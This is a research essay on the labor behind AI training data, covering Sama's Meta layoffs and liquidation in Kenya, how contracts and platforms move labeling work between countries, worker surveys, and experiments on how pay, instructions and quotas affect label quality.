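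Meta paused its work with Sama in March, according to Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000* (2026). Kenya's data protection office confirmed on March 31 that it had opened an investigation on its own initiative. On April 16, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies because Meta had ended a major contract. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama had tried to keep the work and that most of the affected staff belonged to the canceled program. Shopifreaks reports that the affected staff had six days' notice.

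The Bataan export zone shrank over nine years, but Sama's Nairobi office lost these jobs within weeks. Kenyan officials could not have negotiated new labor rules that quickly, even if Meta had wanted them.

The lost jobs may have been good ones by local standards. Sama's country head, Annepeace Alwala, said the affected staff had living wages, full benefits, medical cover and on-site counseling by licensed practitioners (TechTrends, *Over 1,000 Jobs at Risk as Sama Announces Nairobi Office Redundancies*, 2026). These are the company's own claims, made on the day it announced the layoffs.

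One dismissed worker described the job less favorably in Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*. She said she worked from ten at night until six in the morning while Meta's tracking system recorded everything, including her bathroom breaks. Both accounts could be accurate, because a job can come with both health insurance and close surveillance, and losing it can still leave a worker worse off.

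### Why Meta left

The timing of Meta's pause best fits the footage scandal. Meta kept buying labels from Sama for almost four years after Motaung sued, and for a year and a half after it lost its appeal, but paused the work within weeks of the Swedish reports. The worker who spoke to Tech Policy Press said the company had given staff the same explanation. But HapaKenya describes the connection as speculation, and Sama said only that client programs change.

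Some labor advocates attribute Meta's exit to legal liability instead. Equidem's *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns over Meta's evasion* argues that Meta cut ties with Sama to avoid accountability after years of court scrutiny. The labor court had two rulings pending when Meta left, and it decided for the moderators 11 days after Sama announced the layoffs. Meta may have expected to lose. Ending the contract could not cancel claims over past treatment, but it did limit how many new workers could bring similar ones. The main evidence against this explanation is the long delay, since a company that left mainly because of the moderators' lawsuits would probably have left sooner.

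The two explanations overlap because the scandal created new legal risks. Kenya's data protection office was investigating, and more than 150 organizations had signed a letter supporting it. Meta may have been trying to escape Kenyan regulation of the privacy of people in the footage, rather than Kenyan labor standards. If so, a country with equally strong labor laws but a less active privacy regulator could have won the work.

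Meta might also have automated the labeling or given it to its own employees. Either option would have been more attractive after the scandal because fewer outsiders would see the footage. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1000 jobs* notes that contracts of this kind can end suddenly when clients change strategy, automate or move work abroad. However, little public evidence supports either explanation, and AI models had been improving for years without Meta ending the contract. Automation may better explain how Meta could manage without Sama's staff than why it left that April.

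Meta has also ended a large contract in a rich country. In 2025 the Canadian firm Telus laid off 2,062 people who had moderated content for Meta in Barcelona, citing the end of the contract. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a small union is suing both companies and that the union calls the layoffs retaliation. The case weakens any explanation that depends on conditions specific to Kenya, and it would fit a general move away from outsourced moderators. However, more than half of the dismissed workers had already started legal action over alleged pay discrimination, so the case also fits the liability explanation.

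Finding out where the work went would be the best way to decide between these explanations. If another vendor is now labeling the same kind of footage in a country with weaker courts, the liability explanation becomes more likely. If nobody outside Meta sees the footage anymore, privacy is the better explanation. If the labeling has stopped or a model now does it, the Kenyan lawsuits may have had little to do with the decision.

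The contract also ended after the Senate had passed the bill that was supposed to make Kenya more attractive, so the bill's offer of protection from lawsuits was not enough to keep Meta. Meta may have given up on the bill because it was stuck in the National Assembly, or may never have cared about it.

### Sama's liquidation

In April, Sama said it would continue data annotation and model evaluation, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. On November 9, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama was winding down its operations and liquidating its assets, based on a letter to creditors that TIME had seen.

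Sama blamed the lawsuits, and defending several cases since 2022 must have been expensive. But it had also just lost the Meta contract, which supported a significant part of its Nairobi operations, and WeeTracker says it had no diversified income to fall back on. Sama might have survived either one alone. A company in this position also has reason to emphasize the lawsuits, since relying too heavily on one customer is management's mistake.

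Supporters of the bill can now argue that litigation destroyed a large employer, as Ruto had warned. The liquidation also strengthens the case against the liability clause. If vendors alone were responsible for workers' claims, Sama's former staff would have to compete with its other creditors for its remaining assets. Because the bill has not become law, the moderators can still pursue Meta, which has far more money.

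### A comparison with ride-hailing

The record shows that Kenyan lawmakers heard a threat to leave the country, but not how differently they would have acted without it. Kenya's treatment of ride-hailing is a rough comparison, because Uber needs drivers in Nairobi to serve passengers there and can't move that work to another country.

According to SOMO, Kenya's transport authority proposed capping the commission that ride-hailing companies take from drivers at 15 percent, when Uber was charging 25 percent and its rival Bolt 20 percent. The two companies jointly warned that a cap would deter foreign investment and eliminate tens of thousands of economic opportunities. In 2022 the government set the cap at 18 percent. Uber challenged the rules in court, drivers went on strike, and Uber then withdrew its case and said it would comply. In November 2025 a transport union said it planned to sue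 both companies for charging more than the cap, so compliance may have been incomplete.

Both industries warned of lost jobs and investment. The government still imposed a new rule on the companies that had to stay near their customers, but it drafted a bill that would limit workers' claims against companies in the industry that could leave. We would expect this difference if being able to leave gives employers more influence.

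The comparison is flawed, though. Drivers are numerous and visible, and their strikes disrupt a city. SOMO itself gives their organizing much of the credit for the commission limit. But moderators and annotators work in closed offices under confidentiality agreements, and a strike by them would mostly inconvenience a company in California.

Kenya is also an unusual host because it has independent courts, a constitution that protects unions, active journalists, and lawyers with foreign support. That is why there is so much evidence about Sama, and why the case may be a poor guide to countries where workers can't sue. In those countries, vendors would have no lawsuits to complain about, and governments could keep protections weak without announcing it publicly.

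Mutemi, who represents the workers, told SOMO that other governments "are now scared because they have seen what Meta did in Kenya." She may be right, but the evidence would have to come from those governments. For example, if a ministry in Ghana or Uganda dropped a plan to protect data workers after April 2026 and cited Kenya's losses as the reason, that would be much stronger evidence that the pressure spreads between host countries.

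## How contracts and platforms move work between countries

Kenyan judges can order Sama to pay its staff, but they have little control over what a foreign client pays Sama. That price largely determines what a vendor can offer its workers, who rarely see the contract that sets it. The same contract usually covers how fast and accurate the work must be and how easily the client can leave.

### What OpenAI paid Sama

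The best-known example is Sama's work for OpenAI. In late 2021 the two companies signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total, MobileSyrup reports. Sama's Kenyan staff read and labeled passages of text, some about child abuse, torture or suicide, so that OpenAI could build a tool to detect such content. The details come from Time's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), an investigation based on internal documents, payslips and interviews with four workers.

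OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. That was six to nine times what the workers took home, according to an investigation quoted in Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think*. BigDATAwire gives the pay range for the lowest-paid labelers.

| | Per hour | Share of OpenAI's rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payment to Sama | $12.50 | 100% |
| Take-home pay of the lowest-paid labelers | $1.32 to $1.44 | About 11% |
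| Highest take-home pay in the reported range | $2.00 | 16% |

Sama told Time that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, and the salaries of the project's quality analysts and team leaders. This explanation is plausible, and comparing the $12.50 with take-home pay exaggerates the gap because take-home pay excludes tax. But without a breakdown of Sama's costs, outsiders can't tell how much of the remainder was profit.

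At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work, so raising every labeler's pay by a dollar an hour would have cost about $16,000, plus tax. OpenAI could probably have afforded the raise, since by January 2023 it was reportedly in talks that would value it at $29 billion, but neither company had much commercial reason to offer one.

The two sides also disagreed about the workload. Workers described a quota of 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said it was 70. At OpenAI's hourly rate, each passage would cost $1.61 at 70 per shift and $0.45 at 250. A vendor can therefore make its labels much cheaper by raising the quota, without cutting hourly wages, and a minimum-wage law does not prevent this.

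OpenAI said that Sama managed the workers' pay and mental health support, according to Business Today Kenya. Kenyan wage law applied to Sama as the employer, not to OpenAI, even though OpenAI's payments limited what Sama could spend. Sama did have some power, and it ended all its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, because of the traumatic material. Dropping Meta would have been much harder, because Meta supported a large part of Sama's Nairobi office.

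### Targets and unpaid time

Platforms usually pay per item, so a worker's hourly wage depends on speed. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes Brazilians who checked posts and advertisements for Meta through the vendor Appen. They earned about ten cents a post and had to check 40 an hour, or one every 90 seconds. They received $3.50 for each hour they completed successfully.

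Rejected work and time spent looking for tasks quickly reduce such a rate. Suppose a worker completes 40 items in an hour, which would pay $3.50 if the platform accepted them all. If the platform rejects a fifth of them and the worker spends another 15 unpaid minutes searching for tasks, the worker earns $2.80 for an hour and a quarter, or $2.24 an hour. Dias puts average pay for data work in Brazil at under $2.

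Salaried workers can also end up working unpaid hours. Fairwork (2025), a research project at the University of Oxford that scores companies on working conditions, interviewed 32 people who worked or had recently worked for Sama in Kenya and Uganda. Some said that work to meet targets, task corrections and meetings could fall outside their paid hours. If a client demands 99 percent accuracy, unpaid corrections shift part of the cost of that accuracy to the workers. After Fairwork raised the issue, Sama changed its overtime policy to count compulsory activities as paid time.

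Sama also began calculating daily targets automatically from each team's average performance. This should keep targets realistic, but only if the average reflects normal hours. If people stay late to finish and the system doesn't record the extra time, their output could raise the target for everyone.

### What workers sign

Few researchers have seen data workers' employment contracts. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, obtained some through European privacy law. The law gives people a right to the personal data a company holds about them, and it can apply to workers outside Europe if the company operates in Europe. Five moderators in Kenya and Nigeria sent requests to Sama, which has offices in the Netherlands, and to Teleperformance, which has its headquarters in Paris. After up to five months of correspondence, four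 had received a contract or appointment letter, and two had also received their confidentiality agreements.

The documents gave the employers a great deal of freedom. Teleperformance's contracts set a working week of 45 to 48 hours and allowed managers to require more. Teleperformance and Sama both offered bonuses of up to 20 percent of monthly pay for meeting targets, but the contracts did not specify the targets. Sama could change a worker's workplace and require travel outside Kenya. One document described moderation only in customer service terms and did not mention disturbing material.

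A client's decisions affect a worker's security most clearly through contract length. Sama renewed one worker's contract twice for a year, then for a single week, then for three months. Fairwork found in 2025 that Sama had begun matching fixed-term contracts to the length of the client's project. Fairwork counted this as an improvement because workers on long projects no longer had to depend on repeated short renewals. But the change also means a worker's contract can end when the client's project does. Sama paid no severance when it let a contract expire, and workers could then wait unpaid, "on the bench," for a new project. Sama had no permanent contracts for these workers, even after several years.

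This arrangement gives a vendor little reason to try to keep a client for its workers' sake. The vendor can let the workers' contracts expire if the client leaves at the end of their term, but it has to announce redundancies if the client leaves partway through, as Meta did in April 2026.

The confidentiality agreements also made it harder to enforce the law. Sama's agreement covered information about employees and the company's operations, which could include workers' own hours and targets. It lasted for five years after the job ended. The company could seek compensation and ask a court to stop a worker from speaking. Tighanimine and colleagues argue that such terms discourage organizing and testimony. Clients have legitimate secrets, such as unreleased products and users' private data, but protecting these doesn't require workers to keep quiet about their hours.

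Five people are far too few to show what most contracts contain, and all five had already spoken publicly about their working conditions. GIZ reports that many data workers in Asia and Africa have no written terms at all.

### Who answers to the host country's law

Every company between the client and the worker makes it harder for the worker to find out who is responsible. An Egyptian who used Microsoft's platform told Raymond and colleagues that Microsoft's system paid the vendor Clickworker, which held the money for 39 days before sending it to PayPal. The worker then waited until the start of the next month to transfer it to a card issued through the Egyptian post office. If a payment disappeared, an Egyptian labor inspector would have no local employer to visit. Another 120 respondents relied on unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get their money.

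Egypt adopted a new labor law in 2025, but Raymond and colleagues found that it doesn't cover Egyptians who work for foreign platforms. The law still ties workers' rights to traditional employment, so these workers have no minimum wage.

A worker may not know which company to complain about. Dias found projects on data work platforms that gave only a nickname, not the client's name. One of them, "Spoofy Doo," paid Egyptians $50 to record videos that imitated security camera footage.

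Clients impose conditions on vendors on matters they consider important. Silva found that Amazon screens the labeling vendors on its cloud marketplace for cybersecurity and checks whether their employees sign confidentiality agreements. She found no sign in her public sources that it screens them for working conditions, though Amazon may have private requirements. The security checks still show that a large client can enforce standards at a vendor in another country.

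### When clients change vendors

Work can move for reasons other than labor standards. In June 2025 Meta announced it would buy 49 percent of Scale AI. Google, which had supplied about $150 million of Scale's revenue, or roughly a fifth, then cut ties with Scale, reportedly because it did not want Meta to learn its plans. A month later Scale announced it would cut 200 employees and 500 contractors. No host government could have kept those jobs by weakening its labor laws, because Google's reported concern was secrecy.

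Google's decision to drop Appen is a more likely case of a client reacting to higher wages. American workers training the model now called Gemini won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after complaints and organizing. A year later, in 2024, Google ended the contract, which had provided about 30 percent of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would give the work to new suppliers. That could mean it wanted lower costs, but a client might also leave over quality or to have fewer vendors. Silva doesn't say where the new suppliers' workers lived, so the case shows how a raise may lead a client to drop a vendor, but not that the work went to a poorer country.

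### How platforms leave a country

A platform can leave a country faster than an outsourcing firm because it has no office to close and no employees to dismiss. Remotasks, the crowdwork platform owned by Scale AI, withdrew from Kenya in March 2024. *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* (Wanga, 2024) quotes the platform's email to users: "We are discontinuing operations in your current location effective March 8, 2024." The email gave no specific reason, and the site blocked users who tried to log in.

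The journalist Jon Gold, citing an investigation by the news site Rest of World, reported that workers in Nigeria and Pakistan also lost access that month. The platform also blocked new registrations in other countries, and the company cited "enhanced security protocols."

Scale later gave AFP a different account. It acknowledged reducing its presence in Kenya, but said it had closed labelers' accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for all completed tasks. Kenyan labelers said it still owed them money, and their association was considering legal action. For *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers*, Okinyi (2024) interviewed people who described frozen earnings. Okinyi had worked for Remotasks and is an organizer of the moderators' union, so he is sympathetic to the workers, but his interviews support the complaint that the platform did not pay everyone.

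An email about ending operations in a "location" is hard to reconcile with Scale's claim that individual workers had broken the rules. The two could still be consistent if Scale suspected widespread fraud in Kenya and found it cheaper to close every account there than to investigate each one. Nothing in the company's explanations suggests that Kenyan labor law was the reason. The withdrawal also came eight months before the Kenyan government proposed its bill to attract outsourcing firms.

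When Sama lost the Meta contract, it had to announce redundancies, so the public learned that 1,108 people were affected. Okinyi writes that Remotasks closed thousands of accounts across Africa, but the number of people who lost regular income is unknown. Platform workers are legally self-employed, so a platform doesn't normally have to notify a labor ministry or give it figures when it closes their accounts.

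### Pay by country

Platforms can also change what they pay in a country without leaving it. Dias found that one project, which asked people for photos and short videos of their identity documents, paid $25 in the United States, $9 in Brazil, and $7 in India, the Philippines and Mexico. A focus-group participant in the Egyptian study complained that tasks paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 abroad, though the participant may have been comparing different tasks.

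These differences can arise without countries undercutting one another. A client that wants examples of passports from every country can't replace an American passport with an Indian one. It can offer each group about as much as it takes to find volunteers, and poorer people tend to accept less. But for a task that anyone could do, such as outlining a car, a client could send all the work to the cheapest country.

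Some workers try to appear to be in another country. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in which owners of American and European accounts hire people elsewhere, usually in poorer countries, to do the tasks and split the pay with them. If someone in Nairobi can give up part of an American rate and still earn more than the Kenyan rate, the lower Kenyan rate probably doesn't reflect an inability to do the work. The practice also creates a security problem for platforms, because a client that pays for American judgments may unknowingly get Kenyan ones.

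The better-paid work is often unavailable to people in poorer countries. Okeke (2026) reports in *Nigeria's AI Training Workers Are Being Locked Out* that Nigerians can't get onto the most valuable platforms. The Nigerian government could offer tax breaks to a firm that opened an office in Lagos, but it has little to offer a foreign platform that doesn't accept its citizens.

### Venezuela's cheap labor

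Venezuela became a major source of data work without trying to attract it. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) draws on interviews with 38 workers and an analysis of web traffic and annotation instructions. Posada set out to study data workers across Latin America during the pandemic, but focused on Venezuela because most of the people he encountered lived there. Hendrix's introduction to an interview with him, *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (2026), says that Venezuelans became some of the industry's most important workers during their country's economic collapse.

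The collapse made Venezuelans cheap to hire in dollars. As the currency lost value, local salaries bought less and less, even for people with degrees. If a teacher's monthly salary falls to the equivalent of $20, a platform that pays 50 cents an hour matches it in one 40-hour week. The same rate would attract few people in a country where teachers earn $400 a month. The platform can hire Venezuelans without a tax holiday or an exemption from labor law, as long as they have computers and some way to receive dollars.

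This is a rival explanation to competition between states. If governments' concessions attract data work, it should grow after a country cuts taxes or weakens its laws. If economic crises attract it, it should grow after a currency collapse or a rise in unemployment, even where the law stays the same. Venezuela clearly fits the crisis explanation better. A crisis also causes problems for clients, such as the power cuts and slow internet described in Tubaro and colleagues' study, so a government is unlikely to choose one as a way to compete.

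But a country's economic troubles don't explain Karnataka's exemption for technology firms or the Kenyan president's promise to protect Sama from lawsuits. In both cases, officials were trying to keep or attract employers with local offices. Platforms need much less help from governments, so workers' lack of alternatives probably matters more to where platform work goes.

A crisis can also make it harder to raise standards later. If Venezuela extended its minimum wage to platform workers, a foreign platform could ignore the law or close the workers' accounts. An economic recovery would help workers more reliably, because they could turn down the worst-paid tasks.

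### What workers report

Low pay and insecurity are common across surveys, but the surveys cover different kinds of workers and recruited them in different ways. Pidoux and colleagues sent their questionnaire through the African Content Moderators Union's network. Of the 81 people who replied, 67 were out of work, and nearly all of those who gave their location lived in Kenya. Raymond and colleagues posted their survey as paid tasks on two platforms and received 639 complete responses. Fairwork found its interviewees through unions, researchers and a public call, because Sama refused access to its offices and did not allow a company-wide survey.

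| Source | Workers | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pidoux and colleagues | 81, almost all moderators | Most often $251 to $500 a month |
| Raymond and colleagues | 639 Egyptian platform workers | Average of $1.22 an hour, or $58.76 a month |
| Fairwork | 32 Sama workers in Kenya and Uganda | Salary floor of $238 a month in Kenya |

The African survey may make conditions look worse than average, because people who have lost their jobs and know a union are more likely than others to have complaints. But it may also make some conditions look better, because almost all the respondents were moderators, who could earn more than labelers at Sama. Documents that Tighanimine and colleagues obtained show that Sama offered two moderators 60,000 shillings a month including an allowance, almost twice its later minimum salary for Kenyan staff.

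Fifteen of the 63 people who answered the question about contracts had contracts shorter than three months, and 14 of those 15 had worked for Sama. Seven had no contract. Of those who answered, 44 percent said their contracts required more than eight hours a day, but 61 percent said they actually worked that long. More than four in five feared reprisals if they spoke up, and two thirds complained of strict confidentiality agreements.

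The Egyptian respondents' average monthly income from platforms was well under half the national minimum wage of about $147, but they worked only 12.3 hours a week on average. At $1.22 an hour, a 40-hour week would bring in around $211 a month, more than the minimum, but that many hours are hard to get. Nearly half of respondents had earned less than $30 in the previous month, and extreme swings in income were more common than stable earnings. Since nearly half also had another job, some probably didn't want full-time platform work, but 83 percent said they did platform work mainly because they needed the money.

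Fairwork's scores for Sama show how hard it is to verify an employer's promises. Sama first scored zero out of ten in 2023, then five after it provided more evidence and made 24 changes or commitments. It scored three in the follow-up, which Fairwork finished in October 2025. Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its commitments. A missing point means Fairwork lacked evidence, not necessarily that conditions were bad. Sama's refusal to open its offices made evidence harder to get.

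Sama lost Fairwork's point for a living wage because Sama's calculation left workers' dependents out of food costs. Six months later, when Sama announced layoffs after Meta's exit, its country head said the affected staff earned living wages. Sama and Fairwork may define a living wage differently, but Fairwork's definition is more realistic for annotators with children.

Platforms did no better. Only four of the 16 online work platforms in Fairwork's 2025 assessment ensured that workers earned the minimum wage, according to Allwork.Space's *Report Finds Widespread Worker Exploitation in Online Gig Economy* (2025). HRreview's *Online gig economy exposes global labour protection failures, Oxford study finds* reports that eight platforms had made 56 improvements since 2023. Fairwork (2026) also assessed Tinkogroup, an Estonian vendor whose remote staff live mostly in Ukraine, and recorded 15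 changes to its policies and employment terms.

### States, vendors or workers

Sachenbacher and Salim Wagner argue that the main competition is between workers, citing data workers' accounts of falling pay and growing competition for tasks. In their view, companies can treat workers around the world as a "reserve army," a Marxist term for a pool of people whose need for work keeps wages down. They also say that companies send work to countries with comparatively lax labor laws, so government policy is still part of their explanation.

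Their argument fits platforms best, because a Venezuelan and a Kenyan can seek the same task without a local firm or government first winning a contract. But country-specific pay and account closures mean they don't always compete in one open market. A platform can decide which countries may see a task and how much workers in each will earn, so a Kenyan willing to work for less than an American may never get the chance. Venezuelans may compete mainly with one another for the tasks the platform offers them.

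Outsourcing involves competition at several levels. Sama competes with other vendors for clients, and Kenya competes with other countries to host Sama. Sama's workers also compete with unemployed people in Nairobi. An image annotator whom Fairwork calls Faith said that when staff raised problems, managers reminded them how many others would take the job. That threat would work even without competition from other countries.

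Each of the three kinds of competition should leave different evidence. If competition between workers keeps pay low, pay should fall when a platform admits more people, even if no law changes. If competition between vendors keeps pay low, pay should fall after a client invites new bids, including bids from firms in the same city. If states are competing, they should grant legal concessions to employers that could leave. Platforms and vendors hold most of the data needed for the first two tests, while laws and official statements are public. Researchers may find more evidence of competition between states partly because it is the easiest kind to observe.

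## How pay and working conditions change the quality of labels

A client that moves its labeling to a cheaper vendor saves money only if the new labels are about as good as the old ones. Their quality depends partly on which conditions get worse, because low pay, vague instructions, tight quotas and distressing material affect a worker's judgment in different ways. Most experiments on this were run on Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, so they are better evidence about crowdwork than about outsourcing offices.

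### Pay

Some employers pay more than they have to because the higher wage makes people work better. Economists call this an efficiency wage. In one version of the argument, the employer can't check everything, so it pays enough that workers don't want to risk losing the job. Suppose careless labeling saves a worker effort worth $20 a month, and a careless worker has a one in ten chance each month of being caught and dismissed. Being careful then benefits the worker only if losing the job would cost them more than $200, for instance through weeks without work or a worse job afterwards.

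Higher pay means workers lose more if they are dismissed, but a vendor has cheaper ways to discourage carelessness. If it checked more labels and caught carelessness every second month, the prospect of losing $40 through dismissal would be enough to deter it. Dismissal also hurts more where jobs are scarce, even if the pay is poor. When managers at Sama reminded staff how many others would take their jobs, they gave them a reason to be careful at no cost to the company.

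Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested pay and instructions together. They recruited 307 people in Europe and North America through Prolific to judge whether 100 photographs of building entrances showed barrier-free access for a wheelchair user. One group got only a vague standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Another got precise rules: no steps, a doorstep of at most two centimeters, and a handrail on any ramp. A third got incomplete rules that left out the measurement and the handrail. Some people in each group could earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct.

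| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vague standard | 74.9% |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% |
| Full rules | 85.6% |
| Full rules and a bonus | 86.7% |
| Everyone without a bonus | 78.2% |
| Everyone with a bonus | 80.1% |

Giving workers the full rules raised accuracy by almost 11 percentage points, and offering a bonus raised it by about two. The bonus made a statistically significant difference only for people with the full rules. Luck may be one reason, since someone who labels 75 percent of images correctly has only about an even chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, while someone as accurate as the full-rules group has about an 84 percent chance. Extra effort is less worthwhile when workers can't tell which answers will count as correct.

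The experiment is weaker evidence about wages than about instructions, because Laux and colleagues rewarded accuracy and did not test higher base pay. It is also unclear how generous the bonus was, because the paper gives the base pay as £4.50 for a task that took under five minutes, but participants were told it was £4.50 an hour. The result on instructions has a flaw too. The researchers used the full rules to decide the correct answers, so a person given the vague standard could lose points for reasonably judging a ramp without a handrail to be "accessible."

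In 2009, Mason and Watts varied the fixed payment for tasks on Mechanical Turk and let workers do as many as they liked. Higher pay increased the amount of work but not its quality. They attributed this to anchoring, which means judging a number by the first one we see. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, suggest a simpler reason. If the payment per task is fixed, a worker earns most by doing each task just well enough and moving on to the next.

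Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, explain much of the conflict between studies of pay and quality. They paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article containing 20 spelling mistakes. Some workers also got an unconditional extra dollar, while others got it only if they found at least 75 percent of the mistakes that other workers had found. Both groups found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than workers without a bonus. Higher pay improved quality, probably because workers were unsure how many mistakes they had to find to get paid at all, so they looked harder when more money was at stake. According to Ho and colleagues, earlier experiments had used easy tasks or had given workers a clearer idea of how much work was enough.

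The type of task mattered as well. Bonuses hardly improved handwriting transcription, where workers already got 95 percent of the words right. They didn't help with recordings of heavily accented speech either, although accuracy there was only 75 percent. Workers who spent longer on the recordings did no better, so they probably could not make out the words however hard they tried. Bonuses improve labels only on tasks where extra effort helps. Extra effort is likely to help workers check the facts in a chatbot's answer, but it may not help them judge whether the answer sounds friendly.

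These results give clients a stronger reason to offer bonuses than to raise wages. In the proofreading experiment, the conditional bonus worked as well as the unconditional one, and the total cost per worker was 97 cents instead of $1.50. A client that cares only about quality would choose the conditional bonus, which leaves a slow or unlucky worker with nothing extra.

Pay cuts may harm work quality more than steady low pay does. Yin and colleagues gave workers two picture puzzles in a row, each with five differences to find and a bonus for finding them all. When the bonus was the same for both puzzles, workers did equally well with 4 cents or 32. When it fell from 32 cents to 4, their results on the second puzzle dropped by 0.62 differences relative to workers offered 4 cents both times. Raising the bonus from 4 cents to 32 improved results by only 0.30. If this carries over to longer jobs,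 competition that drives pay down could hurt quality for a while even if steady low pay does not.

Workers are probably also more likely to repay a raise with better work when the job is longer. Ho and colleagues describe a study on oDesk, a platform for larger projects, in which workers accepted a job at $3 an hour and then learned they would get $4. They did better work than people who had been offered either $3 or $4 from the start. Ho and colleagues found no such effect on Mechanical Turk, but their task took about nine minutes, while the oDesk jobs took about three hours.

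Higher pay can also reduce the quality of labels. Nesta's *What improves the performance of crowdworkers analysing tweets for disaster relief* found that it sometimes made labels less accurate, though the researchers had trouble recruiting enough participants. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023), which drew on 148 usable survey responses from Mechanical Turk workers, concludes that very high pay attracts spammers, which makes careful workers rush to get tasks before the spammers take them all. A vendor that raises the wages of its existing staff would largely avoid this problem, because it comes from open platforms.

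### Instructions and training

Clear instructions are probably the cheapest way to improve labels, because a client can write them once and use them for millions of items. In the experiment with building entrances, clear instructions made each image take about 15 percent longer to label, but people reported trouble with 14 images instead of 18. Laux and colleagues estimate that the choice of instructions mattered roughly six times as much as whether someone had labeled data before.

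In a study of biomedical image labeling, Rädsch and colleagues (2023) found that adding example pictures to the instructions improved labels substantially, while longer descriptions alone did not. They also found that annotators at four professional labeling companies did consistently better than Mechanical Turk workers. This suggests that clients get better labels for the higher price of a managed workforce, but the comparison can't show whether the difference came from training, experience, pay or the companies hiring more capable people.

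*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also found that crowdworkers lagged behind, with 165 recruits in the United States agreeing less with the study's own human coders than language models did. The gap remained even on tasks where the coders agreed well with one another, so ambiguous texts can't fully explain it. These crowdworkers lived in a rich country, which is a reason to be cautious about blaming poor labels on the host country.

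Workers often want to know the purpose of a question, which clients hold back. When Huang and colleagues asked workers what would help with confusing questions, such as judging the sentiment of a text, 69 percent wanted this information. The survey doesn't show that explaining the purpose makes labels more accurate, but it would cost little to test.

### Piece rates and time pressure

Piece rates, or payment per label, reward workers for rushing. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out that hourly pay doesn't necessarily solve this, because a vendor may still set quotas to keep its prices low. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues) found that the method of payment can make work faster but lower its quality.

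Mason and Watts (2009) found that a quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate. This is the best evidence here that piece rates themselves do harm, but it doesn't show that a vendor's quota is good for quality. A quota still rewards rushing if people have to stay late to meet it, though not if most can meet it comfortably.

The evidence on whether more time improves labels is mostly correlational. In Ho and colleagues' proofreading task, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found. People who could earn the bonus for labeling entrances spent 27 percent longer on each image. But careful people may work more slowly, and neither experiment tested the effect of time directly by setting deadlines at random. Forcing people to slow down may not help. Workers told Huang and colleagues that when a task has a minimum response time, they often do something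 else until it has passed.

Whether a pace is too fast depends on the task. People labeled the entrances quite accurately at about three seconds each, so the 90 seconds per post that Meta's Brazilian checkers had may have been plenty for an obvious case. But a worker comparing two long answers about tenancy law would hardly have time to read them in 90 seconds, let alone check them.

### Workers who ask a chatbot

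A hurried worker can also paste the task into a chatbot. *Crowd Workers Widely Use LLMs for Text Production* estimated in 2023 that 33 to 46 percent of workers on Mechanical Turk had done so when summarizing scientific abstracts. Newer estimates vary widely, largely because they measure different things.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen responses they believed came from a chatbot, though this does not show what share of answers was affected. They mostly relied on writing style and unusually fast completion, which are unreliable signs. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one laboratory saw evident chatbot answers in up to 45 percent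 of submissions.

Keystroke records are better evidence because they can show that a person could not have typed an answer. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyzed these records for 928 people on Prolific between May and July 2025. About 9 percent submitted answers consistent with using AI or other outside help, even though the researchers had tried to deter it.

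The lowest estimate comes from a study funded by Prolific, which has a financial interest in the result. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reported in April 2026 that fewer than 1 percent of around 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies contained text that was probably not human. On Mechanical Turk, about 16 percent of 400 responses did. A critic objected that outsiders can't test Prolific's detection tool. The study also looked mainly for automated respondents, so it may have missed people who asked a chatbot for help with one or two questions.

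All these estimates concern written answers. A preference label is usually a single click, with no prose style to examine and few keystrokes to count, so chatbot use could be more or less common in preference labeling. The estimates also don't show that low pay causes chatbot use. Well-paid workers save time by asking a chatbot too, though they have more to lose if the vendor finds out.

Chatbot help does not always make labels worse. In the keystroke study, people who seemed to have had help scored higher than the others, by as much as 1.5 standard deviations. If language models agree with trained coders more closely than crowdworkers do, a worker who copies a model's answer may well improve the label. A client that only wants correct categories loses mainly by overpaying, since it could get the same answers from a model for less.

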